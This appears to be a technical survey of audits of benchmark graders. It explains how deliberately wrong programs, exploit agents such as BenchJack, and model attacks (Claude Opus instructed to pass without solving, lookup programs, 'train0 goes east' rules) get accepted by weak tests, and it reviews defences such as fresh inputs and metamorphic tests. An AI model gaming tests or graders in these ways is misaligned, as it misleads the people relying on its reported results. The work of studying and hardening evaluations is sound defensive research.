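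The researchers then gave both graders three kinds of code that should fail: changes from which a language model had deleted about half, the code as it was before the change, and changes from a different task.

| Code submitted | Submissions | Accepted by the checklist | Accepted by the test commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's change | 72 | 100% | 100% |
| About half of it removed | 66 | 47.0% | 42.4% |
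| Code before the change | 69 | 0% | 58.0% |
| Another task's change | 70 | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The checklist accepted one of the 70 unrelated changes, and the test commands accepted 36. Many of those commands existed before the developer changed anything, and some only build the program. On such a task, the test-command grader is close to a runtime-only grader, even though the command it runs is called a test.

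The grader accepted untouched code more often than half-changed code. Untouched code builds, but a change with half of its parts missing may not, so the rejections of half-changed code were probably due more to broken builds than to missing features.

The 47% is harder to interpret because some of those acceptances may have been right. Half of a change can work if the missing half was a tidy-up or a comment, and the researchers did not look for an input that made each half-made change fail.

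The top row is 100% by construction, because Paltenghi and Chandra kept only the changes that both graders accepted. Of the 81 changes that both graders originally finished grading, nine were rejected by at least one grader. All nine had passed the company's own checks and were in use. The researchers attributed the rejections to faults in the grading, such as a test command that needed software missing from the test machine. Requiring both graders to accept a change would therefore have rejected 11% of the working changes in the full set.

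### Aiming a probe at one part of a grader

The probes described so far would suit almost any task. An auditor who knows how a grader works can design more targeted ones, as *QEncodeBench* (Che, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did for graders of quantum circuits.

The benchmark's circuits are phase oracles. A quantum computer can hold all possible inputs at once, each with a weight. A phase oracle flips the sign of the weight for each input that solves a given puzzle and leaves the other weights unchanged. Search algorithms then use the flipped signs to find a solution.

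An ordinary test runs the circuit on one input and measures the output. A correct phase oracle returns that input, possibly with its sign flipped, but the measurement cannot detect the flip. These tests accepted 133 of the 480 circuits written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and all 133 were wrong. Increasing the number of tests per circuit from 16 to 64 made no difference.

The first probe in the list, an empty circuit, would have revealed this flaw before any model was graded. An empty circuit also returns every input unchanged, so a grader of this kind has to accept it. Testing each circuit on just four random mixtures reduced the share of wrong circuits accepted to 1.2% or less.

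The benchmark's own grader first runs a quick check of each circuit on an equal mixture of all inputs and on two random mixtures. If the circuit passes, the grader simulates it on every possible input (at most 4,096). The researchers tested this grader with 16 wrong circuits, each aimed at a particular blind spot, and it rejected all of them. One circuit ignores a condition of the puzzle, another uses "and" where it needs "or", and a third flips every sign twice, which changes nothing.

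Two of the 16 wrong programs were included to test the quick check. They move inputs around in a way that leaves the equal mixture looking right. Both passed the check when it ran without the random mixtures, so the random mixtures catch errors that the equal mixture misses. To test whether the grader accepts correct programs, the researchers shifted all the signs in each reference circuit together, which makes no difference to a search. The grader accepted these too.

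In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) accepted a grader, which they call a judge, only after testing it with deliberately wrong programs. The benchmark's 322 contest problems require a program to find a hidden answer by asking the judge a limited number of questions. Language models wrote many of the judges. Each judge had to agree with the official verdicts on 15 correct and 15 wrong programs written by people, and reject 15 programs that the researchers had altered to make them wrong. Some altered programs broke the rules for messages, some asked too many questions, and others contained a small error in logic. If a judge gave the wrong verdict on any of these 45 programs, the models tried again, up to three times. Human experts had to intervene on 31 problems.

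This is a demanding entry test, but it doesn't measure a judge's error rate, because the researchers revised each judge until it made no mistakes on the 45 programs. Their later check is better evidence. Where a contest site allowed it, they manually submitted up to five new model-written programs per problem and compared the site's verdicts with those of their own judges.

### Adding one check at a time

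Testing with deliberately wrong programs can also show which part of a grader is worth the effort. Ray built a deliberately weak grader for small Python tasks, such as reversing a string or counting vowels. It ran only the visible tests and accepted any program that printed the expected text, even if the function didn't return it. Ray then generated 100 wrong programs in each of ten runs. The weak grader accepted 55.7% of them, while a strict grader accepted none.

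To see where the difference came from, Ray added the missing checks in order and counted how many of 100 wrong programs still passed:

| Checks in place | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Visible tests, printed text counts | 55 |
| The function must return the answer | 26 |
| Hidden tests added | 0 |
| Function name checked | 0 |
| Time limit added | 0 |

The last two checks appear to add nothing, but that may only be because Ray added them last, when no wrong programs were left to catch. A time limit is still worth having, since a program that never finishes would otherwise hold up the grader.

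All 100 programs were wrong, so this experiment, like the one with the JSON validator, cannot reveal false rejections. To check for them, Ray ran a smaller study with 16 wrong programs and four correct ones. The weak grader accepted all 20, and the strict one accepted only the four correct programs.

Another of Ray's experiments shows how much the result depends on which probes are used. In the first round, the weak code grader accepted about 53% of the programs while the strict one rejected them. Ray then took the programs that the weak grader had wrongly accepted, altered them slightly and submitted them again, and the figure rose to 100%. The grader was the same in both rounds, so each figure is its false acceptance rate only for a particular set of wrong programs.

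### What it means when no probe gets through

One accepted probe proves that the grader makes mistakes, because the program is known to be wrong, but a rejected probe is much weaker evidence that the grader is reliable.

The calculation for random tests of a program also works here, with the grader in the program's place. If the grader would accept a share p of all wrong programs of a certain kind, the chance that it rejects n of them picked at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

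**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).**

For 16 probes, the bound is about 17%. Ray had a grader that rejected all 16, and so did Che and colleagues. On those numbers alone, either grader could be accepting one wrong program in six. For eight probes, as in the *Accelerate Bench* controls, the bound is 31%.

The formula works for false rejections too. Ray's strict grader accepted all four correct programs, so its false rejection rate could still be as high as 53%.

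Che and colleagues' grader simulates every possible input before it accepts a circuit, so it doesn't depend on a lucky choice of tests. That is a much better reason to trust it than its rejection of 16 probes. The probes mainly check for mistakes in the grader's own code.

A bigger problem is that the bound assumes a random sample, but people write probes to match weaknesses they have already thought of. In the worked audit, the grader with fresh random lists rejected all three probes, for an upper bound of 63%. Yet it would nearly always accept the program that starts from `best = 0` and fails only when every number in the list is negative. If most of the wrong programs that models write for this task had that bug, the grader would accept most of them. The bound would still be valid for programs drawn the way the probes were, but it wouldn't apply to the programs that models write.

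For the same reason, a very large number of probes may give less assurance than it seems to. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a grader that rejected all 9,901 outputs that ignored one part of the input, a more general form of the fault in a length-keyed program. The formula gives a bound of 0.03%. But the researchers had used their stress tests to adjust the grader, and all 9,901 outputs shared one kind of fault. When they later froze the grader and audited it with other altered outputs, it accepted three. Two differed from the right answer by a single unit, which was within the stated tolerance, and the third had a distorted shape.

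It helps if someone other than the grader's author writes some of the probes. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) presents a checker for Scratch, a block-based language for beginners. The checker tests whether a change to a program preserves its behaviour. Its own tests include a deliberately bad change for every condition it enforces, but a separate audit still found bad changes that it accepted. In one, a second character on the screen read a value that the change affected, and none of the tests had involved a second character. In *APIFlow-Bench*, a reviewer looked for correct work that the grader would reject and wrong work that it would accept. Six attempts succeeded in a single pass, but nobody recorded how many failed, so a success rate can't be calculated.

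To estimate how often a grader accepts wrong programs written by models, an auditor has to collect a sample of model-written programs and determine which are wrong without relying on the grader. Testing the grader with deliberately wrong programs takes far less work and can come first. If the grader accepts a program that always gives the same output, the larger study isn't worth doing until someone fixes the grader.

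Some wrong programs will still get through, however many probes a grader passes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that its grader gave 20 wrong submissions a score of 0 and five legitimate ones a score of 1, but also states that a benchmark that grades by running tests cannot stop a program from recognising the test inputs and treating them differently from all others.

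## What audits of public coding benchmarks have found

Researchers have also used deliberately wrong programs to audit released benchmarks, including some that AI companies cite when they announce new models. An audit may find that the tests accept wrong work, that they reject correct work, or that a submission can interfere with the test process and set its own result. Only the first fault is a false acceptance, but accounts of these audits sometimes confuse the three.

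In most of the benchmarks below, the task is to write a patch, a set of changes to an existing software project. Each task comes with a reference patch written by the project's developers or the benchmark's creators.

### Interference with the test process

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor for benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and scores submissions, search it for eight known kinds of flaw, and then write a program meant to get the highest score without solving any task. It confirms a flaw by running this program through the benchmark's official entry point, with only the information and actions available to a model under test.

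BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The scores came mainly from design flaws that affected almost every task at once, such as letting submitted code share an environment with the grader. Better tests for individual tasks would not have fixed these flaws, so the scores are little evidence of how good those tests are.

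Separating the two helps. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. In SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack still found working exploits after a round of repairs.

### What remains when the judge is out of reach

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built a grader called SplitBench, which runs submitted code in one place and judges it in another. One DeepSWE task, for example, asks an agent to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter. SplitBench grades it in four steps:

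1. It copies the files that the agent changed into a fresh environment.
2. A judge outside that environment sends in the expression, without the expected answer.
3. A small program runs the expression and returns the result.
4. The judge compares the result with "ace", which it never sends into the environment.

Even if the submitted code takes over its whole environment, it can't pass by falsely reporting that the tests passed, because the judge checks the value itself. However, for many tests of a project's existing features, SplitBench accepts a reported pass or fail.

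AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, to this format. SplitBench's results matched those of the original graders in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons of the same work.

The researchers then told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each task without solving it. It tried each task twice, once with only a description of SplitBench's design and once with the grading code too, but never with the hidden data. Of the 307 attempts that ran to completion, 64 passed, none of them through a flaw in SplitBench. In 47 cases the task's original tests were simply too weak. These cases covered 34 of the 180 tasks, and four of them show how little some tests check:

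| Task | What the tests check | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the tokens in a dataset | The right number appears somewhere in the answer file | A file containing every number below ten million |
| Write one program that works in both C and Python | Three fixed inputs | A table of the three answers |
| Modernise a scientific script | The numbers printed for one fixed input | A program that prints those numbers as constants |
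| Draw random samples from a given distribution | Mainly the statistics of one run on the standard normal distribution | A program that always draws from the standard normal distribution |

The 34 weak tasks were 29 of the 68 converted from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and five of the 112 from DeepSWE. Four newer versions of Terminal-Bench have come out since. On 20 of the 34 tasks, only the attacker that had read the grading code succeeded, so a model that hasn't read it might not find the same weaknesses.

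Three other attempts passed by returning the expected values without including the code the task asked for. One was supposed to add rolling-window statistics to a data library, but it called pandas, another library that already computes them.

The judge could not detect the shortcut because it checks only the returned values, as with the two programs that both return 5050. Hiding the answers better does not change this. Checking how a program gets its answer requires looking at the code or at a record of the agent's work.

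### Asking a model for wrong patches

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for weak tests in 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, a model received the bug description, the tests a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch gave different results from the reference patch.

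By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 found 11 hackable tasks (22.4%). The first version of Rajan's study reported 14 (28.6%), but on three of those tasks the only "wrong" patches that passed were identical to the reference fix or differed from it trivially.

The rate also depends on the attacker. With the same prompt and tests, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. When Rajan removed the reference lines from its prompt, the rate dropped to 32.0%. Without those lines, 28 of the model's 91 passing patches were correct fixes by accident.

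A patch that differs from the reference may still be valid, since bug reports leave many details open. The rate is 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. But some patches were clearly wrong, such as one that applied the required security settings only to the file names that appeared in the test.

The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, Rajan found that between two and four of 16 tasks were hackable.

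A benchmark can still accept wrong programs after it has been repaired. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks and released the remaining 642 as a new version, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Rajan sampled 100 of the 642 and found wrong patches that passed on 23. One patch was a lookup program with 16 stored queries, all taken from the tests. Another was meant to block untrusted arguments but blocked only the two used in the tests.

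### Damaging a correct solution

An auditor can start from a correct patch and break it instead of asking for a wrong one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas* because they wanted to score AI-written graders by their agreement with the official ones, and first had to know which official verdicts to trust.

For each task, the auditors built a set of test submissions. The reference solution must pass. A submission that does nothing must fail, as must a near-miss made by removing one step or changing one value. On some benchmarks they added a harmless variation of the reference, which must pass. They ran every submission through the official grader and excluded tasks whose reference solution failed on their machines. On most of the benchmarks, people reviewed each unexpected verdict to decide whether the grader or the submission was wrong.

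| Benchmark | Defective tasks | What "defective" means |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 | The grader gives full marks to the reference patch with one part missing |
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 | The grader accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 66 | The grader accepts a damaged result that breaks a requirement |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 3 of 70 | The grader accepts a damaged result that breaks a requirement |

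The last two rows make the graders look better than they are because the researchers could test only 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 of the 70 science tasks. Among the tested tasks, the rates are 18% for Terminal-Bench and 8% for science.

On Terminal-Bench, the grader accepted 44 of 133 submissions made by damaging the reference solution, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement. In these, the damage had removed something unimportant, such as a line that only printed a message.

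Some of the 36 tasks in the DeepSWE figure may not have a real fault. The researchers removed one hunk, a block of neighbouring changed lines, at a time, and a hunk may contain nothing that affects behaviour. When they removed single lines instead, an incomplete patch got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of these the missing line was a comment or documentation, so they reported only the result for hunks.

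An AI auditor read the grading code for Agents' Last Exam, where each task has its own grading program, and reported 723 suspected defects. A second AI agent tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 defects on 27 tasks and refuted two. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't score full marks. One grader checked five totals in a set of transactions but not which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a file that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

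### Rechecking work that has already passed

The audits so far show what a grader would accept. Yao and colleagues' TestJack system examines patches that AI agents submitted as real attempts and that passed the benchmark's own tests.

In TestJack, an AI agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, looks for one that the submitted patch may violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference patch passes it and the submitted patch fails it. A second agent then checks that the description requires the tested behaviour, so that a patch isn't judged wrong only because it differs from the reference patch in ways the description allows.

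One failure comes from the scripting-language task described above. The agent also had to let users assign values to a slice, and one patch worked roughly like this when the slice was reversed:

```python
def assign_reversed(target, values):
    n = len(target)
    for i in range(n):
        target[n - 1 - i] = values[i]
```

The function works if `values` is a separate list. When a user writes `a[::-1] = a` with `a = [1, 2, 3]`, both arguments are the same list, and the function overwrites the last item before reading it. The result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The benchmark's tests used only separate lists, so the patch passed.

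TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted attempts, so the overall figure mostly describes that benchmark. Anyone can rerun the test behind each refutation, but an AI agent decided whether the task required what the test checks.

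Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, rechecked patches that passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. They had already removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. A small model then produced 1,854 distinct passing patches, of which 26.1% were false acceptances. They counted a patch as a false acceptance only if two different AI models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that worked both in the original code and with the reference patch.

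This rule misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the problem. The researchers could not determine whether another 37.3% of the patches were wrong. If every one of those were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be 63.4%. Some of the patches confirmed as wrong may also be correct. Two of the researchers each reviewed 15 of the confirmed patches without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 to be wrong, and the other judged 12 to be wrong.

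### When a stopped crash counts as a fix

Benchmarks for repairing security flaws often count a flaw as fixed when an input that used to crash the program no longer does. A patch can pass by making the program reject that input, even if the program should handle it.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested LLM-written patches for 112 past bugs from 84 projects. They checked whether each patch stopped the crash and whether it passed the tests that the project's developers had added with the official fix. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. Of its 101 patches that stopped the crash, 33 failed those tests.

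In one case, the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the programming language PHP. A patch can stop the crash by raising an error whenever either argument isn't text. This patch passes all the older tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which the developers' new test checks. PHP is supposed to accept that call by converting the text '0' to a number.

Some of the 33 patches may be acceptable, because developers' tests can require details the bug report never mentions. But the result makes very high scores on such benchmarks hard to interpret. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks under the benchmark's original checks. According to the paper, some patches may only suppress the crash, and the agent may have remembered published fixes.

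### Tests that reject correct work

The best-known audits, by OpenAI, mainly concern the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, developers screened the tasks to remove overly specific tests that could reject correct solutions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists this problem first.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe this audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

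The 59.4% is also a share of only the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI was likely to find many overly strict tests in the audited group, since a test that rejects correct work makes models fail. The SWE-Gym study shows the same pattern. In its sample of original tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

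Rajan cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A task can be broken because its grader accepts wrong programs or because it rejects correct ones, so this is not a false acceptance rate.

Making tests stricter can cause them to reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a system that wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its developers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch. After they revised or removed those tests, the extra tests still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before.

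### Why the percentages differ

The audits of DeepSWE show how much the method affects the result:

| Audit | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Veritas* | Tasks that accept the reference patch with one hunk missing | 36 of 106 (34.0%) |
| Houlamy and colleagues | Tasks where an attack passed because of weak tests | 5 of 112 (4.5%) |
| Rajan | Tasks where a single attempt at an attack passed | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
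| Yao and colleagues | Passing patches that TestJack refuted | 1,240 of 2,848 (43.5%) |
| Rajan | Passing patches from the public leaderboard that AI reviewers judged wrong | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |

Some of these percentages are shares of tasks and others are shares of patches. A task counts as weak if its tests accept even one wrong patch, even if they also accept many correct ones. In the SWE-Gym study, 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch (52%) had at least one wrong patch accepted, while 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Neither figure is a false acceptance rate, because both leave out the wrong patches that the tests rejected.

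The last two rows both count patches, yet one result is almost fifty times the other. The difference seems to come mainly from how each audit decided which patches were wrong. Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions required, which is close to TestJack's 43.5%. But Rajan then counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models both flagged it and a stricter AI review confirmed it. Both models flagged 47 patches, of which the review confirmed 12, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 as uncertain.

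Rajan also left out the nine tasks where an attack had already succeeded, which probably lowered the count. The two studies also examined different models and attempts, and no person labelled Rajan's cases. Rajan calls the 12 a lower bound, and TestJack's figure depends on how an AI agent read each task description. The true share is probably between 0.9% and 43.5%.

### Whether published scores were wrong

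Finding a weakness by attacking a benchmark doesn't show that the weakness affected any published score. A model trying to solve a task may never write the strange patch that an attacker found.

Rajan tested whether weak tests raise scores, using 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because Sonnet 5.5 could hack only tasks whose tests it could pass at all, and those tasks are also easier for other models to pass. After allowing for this, Rajan found only a modest remaining effect.

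The studies of real attempts show more directly that some published passes were wrong. The 12 patches that Rajan confirmed came from four of the five top-scoring DeepSWE models with downloadable patches, and each now fails a new test that the reference passes. For DeepSWE, TestJack also used attempts that the benchmark's authors had released.

It is still uncertain how far the scores should fall. A score of 50% would drop by less than half a percentage point if 0.9% of passes were wrong, and by almost 22 points if 43.5% were wrong.

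## Tests and code checks that reject shortcut programs

Many of the wrong programs in these audits passed because the grader's inputs were few, fixed or all of one kind. A grader's author can use better inputs, check how the output responds to a change in the input, search for an input that makes a particular program fail, read the code, or require a proof. Each of these methods rejects some wrong programs but can also reject some correct ones.

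### Fresh inputs

For the largest-number task, this generator is enough to stop all three shortcut programs:

```python
def make_suite(rng):
    suite = []
    for n in (1, 2, 3, 10, 1000):
        for _ in range(4):
            suite.append([rng.randint(-10**9, 10**9) for _ in range(n)])
    return suite
```

The grader calls it after the program arrives, with a new secret seed, and gets the expected outputs from a reference solution. Each feature of the suite stops a different program:

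| Feature | Program it stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New lists for every submission | Lookup program | The stored lists don't come up again |
| Different correct answers | Constant program | No single output fits them all |
| Values that don't depend on the length | `return len(xs)` | The largest value almost never equals the length |
| Four lists of each length | Table with one answer per length | One answer can't fit four different lists |

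The last feature matters most when the test suite has to stay fixed, because someone can then submit programs repeatedly and use the scores to build a table of answers indexed by length.

The short lists are meant to catch ordinary bugs. Twenty lists with random lengths up to 1,000 nearly always miss the program that starts from `best = 0`. This suite, also with 20 lists, catches that program about 99% of the time because a list of one or two numbers is often entirely negative. It is about as likely to catch the program that skips the last item.

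AutoCode, by Zhou and colleagues, goes further and generates every possible small input where a problem allows it. Only 39 lists of one to three numbers can be made from −1, 0 and 1, and testing all of them is certain to expose both bugs, through [-1] and [0, 1]. A lookup program could store the answers to all 39, so the grader must also test fresh lists. On 720 recent contest problems, the full AutoCode suite accepted 1.3% of wrong programs written by models. It accepted 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs and 1.6% without the random and extreme ones. The different kinds of input therefore appear to catch many of the same wrong programs.

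When a task has few possible answers, nearly all random inputs may have the same answer. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe in *HARDTESTGEN* how they built HardTests, a collection of tests for 26,600 contest problems. A language model lists the kinds of answer a problem can have and writes a separate input generator for each kind. For the prime-testing task, one generator would produce only primes, so a program that always returns "no" would fail on every one.

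Fresh inputs cause false rejections when the generator breaks the rules of the problem or the reference solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran their tests and four older collections on the same human submissions:

| Test collection | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
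| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five collections reject correct programs far more often than they accept wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues say that illegal inputs are often the cause, and *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. Its validator flagged 28.6% of the inputs in CodeContests as breaking the stated limits. With those inputs removed, CodeContests accepted 99% of correct programs on problems with a simple output comparison. But 99.7% of the inputs in CodeContests+ were legal, so illegal inputs are unlikely to explain most of the 31.6% of correct programs it rejected. Faulty checkers, or differences in compilers and time limits, may explain the rest.

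Generating new tests for each run also makes the verdict partly random, so a program with a rare bug may pass one run and fail the next. If the grader saves the random seed, whoever wrote a rejected program can at least rerun the input that broke it.

### Checking how the output changes

A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article on testing software built on language models, points out that one well-chosen relation can generate millions of test cases.

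In the largest-number task, adding a number larger than all the others must change the answer, and reordering the list must not. The first two rows below test these relations on [8, 3], one of the lists that the lookup program stores. The last two rows are more demanding tests.

| Change to [8, 3] | Requirement | Constant | Lookup | Length-keyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 9 at the end | The output changes | 7 → 7, fail | 8 → 0, pass | 2 → 3, pass |
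| Swap the two numbers | The output stays the same | 7 → 7, pass | 8 → 0, fail | 2 → 2, pass |
| Add 9 at the end | The output becomes 9 | 7 → 7, fail | 8 → 0, fail | 2 → 3, fail |
| Add 100 to each number | The output rises by 100 | 7 → 7, fail | 8 → 0, fail | 2 → 2, fail |

The length-keyed program passes both obvious tests because its output changes when the list gets longer and stays the same when the list is reordered. The change in output proves only that the program depends on the list's length, not that its answer is right.

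A test is much stronger when it specifies what the new output must be, and the tests in the last two rows each reject all three shortcuts. But a program that returns the smallest number still passes the last test, because adding 100 to every number also raises the smallest by 100.

Enough relations together can leave few ways for a program to be wrong. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list gives the same output for every ordering of the list, and always returns the last number when that number is larger than all the others. Then it is right on every list of two or more numbers with a single largest value, because moving that value to the end doesn't change the output. But a grader can check the relations on only some lists, so a metamorphic test has the same sampling limits as any other test.

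These tests can reject correct programs when the relation they check doesn't always hold. Appending a number to a list of 1,000 makes the list longer than the specification allows, and adding 100 to a value can push it above the limit of one billion. A correct program may crash on either input. If the task asked for the position of the largest number instead of its value, the reordering test would fail every correct program.

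**Simulators that ignore their inputs.** *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) uses metamorphic tests on simulators that language models write from business records. People use these simulators to ask what would have happened if something had been different, but the usual check is whether they reproduce the recorded history.

In one set of loan records, every applicant had spent exactly one day filling in a form. A model-written simulator read each applicant's time but used one day for everybody. It reproduced every recorded outcome and got a perfect score. When it was asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, its answer was a day too late.

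The researchers' library, Vouch, has an input-use test that exposes this fault. It picks another applicant, adds an hour to the time that person spent on the form, and runs the simulator again. That applicant's results must change, and nothing may change before the simulator first uses the new value.

Simulators written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers in the study. Requiring the simulators to reproduce history exactly cut that to 207. Adding input-use tests for randomly chosen kinds of change cut it only to 205. Vouch, which picks its tests to match the change in the question, cut it to 5.

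Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 concerned changes to the probabilities that decide which route a case takes. In one example, all six Claude-written loan simulators from one platform ignored the new probabilities and repeated the recorded time of 47,253 seconds, when the correct answer was 207,014. Vouch's routing test finds the first recorded decision that the new probabilities must reverse, then checks whether the simulator reverses it.

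Vouch declined 7.1% of the correct answers. Nearly all of its benefit came from one of the three platforms that produced the simulators. When the researchers changed the rules by adding a worker, every simulator failed the history check, and Vouch accepted no answers.

**Changing the names.** A lookup program relies on recognising details of the test, so a grader can also change the details the program might recognise. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) changes the names in logic puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains and has to write a rule that picks out the ones going east. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is "a train with a red car goes east". The shortcut is to write "train0 goes east". A grader that checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train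 accepts both answers.

The researchers rename every train and car, keep the colours and other properties, and test the same answer again. The rule still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train0. The method also catches lists written to look like general rules. GPT-5 once wrote one whose condition was that the train contained one of several cars identified by name.

Across all the models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. In a small training experiment, a model rewarded under the original check developed the shortcut, but one rewarded under the renamed check did not.

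Renaming should cause no false rejections here, because the names have no meaning in these puzzles. But an answer could still pass after renaming if it listed each eastbound train by its full set of colours and shapes. The evidence also comes from a single benchmark.

### Inputs written to break a program

Some bugs appear only on specific inputs that random testing almost never produces. In Codeforces contests, people look for such inputs by hand to "hack" each other's programs. CodeHacker automates this search with a generator that produces the inputs, a validator and a checker.

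The system first tests its own tools. A language model gives the validator illegal inputs, which it should reject, and odd but legal ones, which it should accept. It gives the checker wrong outputs in the right format, and correct outputs that differ from the reference solution's. If either tool misjudges a test, the system repairs that tool. People had to step in on fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems where checking an answer is also difficult.

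The model then attacks the target program by reading it, running small experiments on it and writing a generator aimed at a suspected weakness. Because the generator is a program, it can print an input with 100,000 items, which a model could hardly write out itself. The model never supplies the expected output, so it can't make one up. The attack succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it and the target fails.

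Shi and colleagues added the resulting tests to CodeContests+ on 2,000 problems:

| Problems | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple output comparison | 85.7% → 96.3% | 96.0% → 95.9% |
| Custom checker | 84.0% → 96.1% | 96.6% → 96.4% |

The false acceptance rate fell from about 15% to about 4%, and the new tests rejected roughly 0.2 percentage points more of the programs labelled correct. Shi and colleagues believe the additional rejected programs have real faults that the old tests missed, which is plausible because each new input had to pass the validator and the reference solution.

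HardTests has a cheaper version of the same idea. The model doesn't see a real submission. It imagines several wrong approaches to the problem, works out where each would fail and writes generators for those situations. He and colleagues measured what each kind of input adds, using programs by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Inputs in the suite | Accepted programs that are right | Correct programs accepted |
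|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a language model | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| Plus random inputs, or inputs for each kind of answer | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| Plus inputs aimed at imagined wrong programs | 79.2% | 91.7% |

These figures are averages over four difficulty levels. The stronger inputs had very little downside, but a fifth of the accepted programs were still wrong. Of the GPT-4o programs that passed the full suite, 93.2% were correct, partly because more of GPT-4o's programs were correct to begin with.

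#### Why known wrong programs are not enough

A test that breaks one wrong program may do nothing to its close relative. The list [2, 5, 1] breaks `return len(xs)`, but this program passes it:

```python
def patched(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 3:
        return max(xs)
    return len(xs)
```

A grader would accept a program that works only on short lists if its tests all came from old shortcuts and used only short lists. The program would fail immediately on new random lists of 10 or 1,000 numbers, so graders should use random tests as well as targeted ones.

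CodeHacker's tests catch some wrong programs that they were not written for. On a benchmark that uses these tests, the success rate dropped from 83.3% to 81.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 51.0% to 47.5% for Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode. The drops measure only the newly caught programs, not how many wrong ones still pass.

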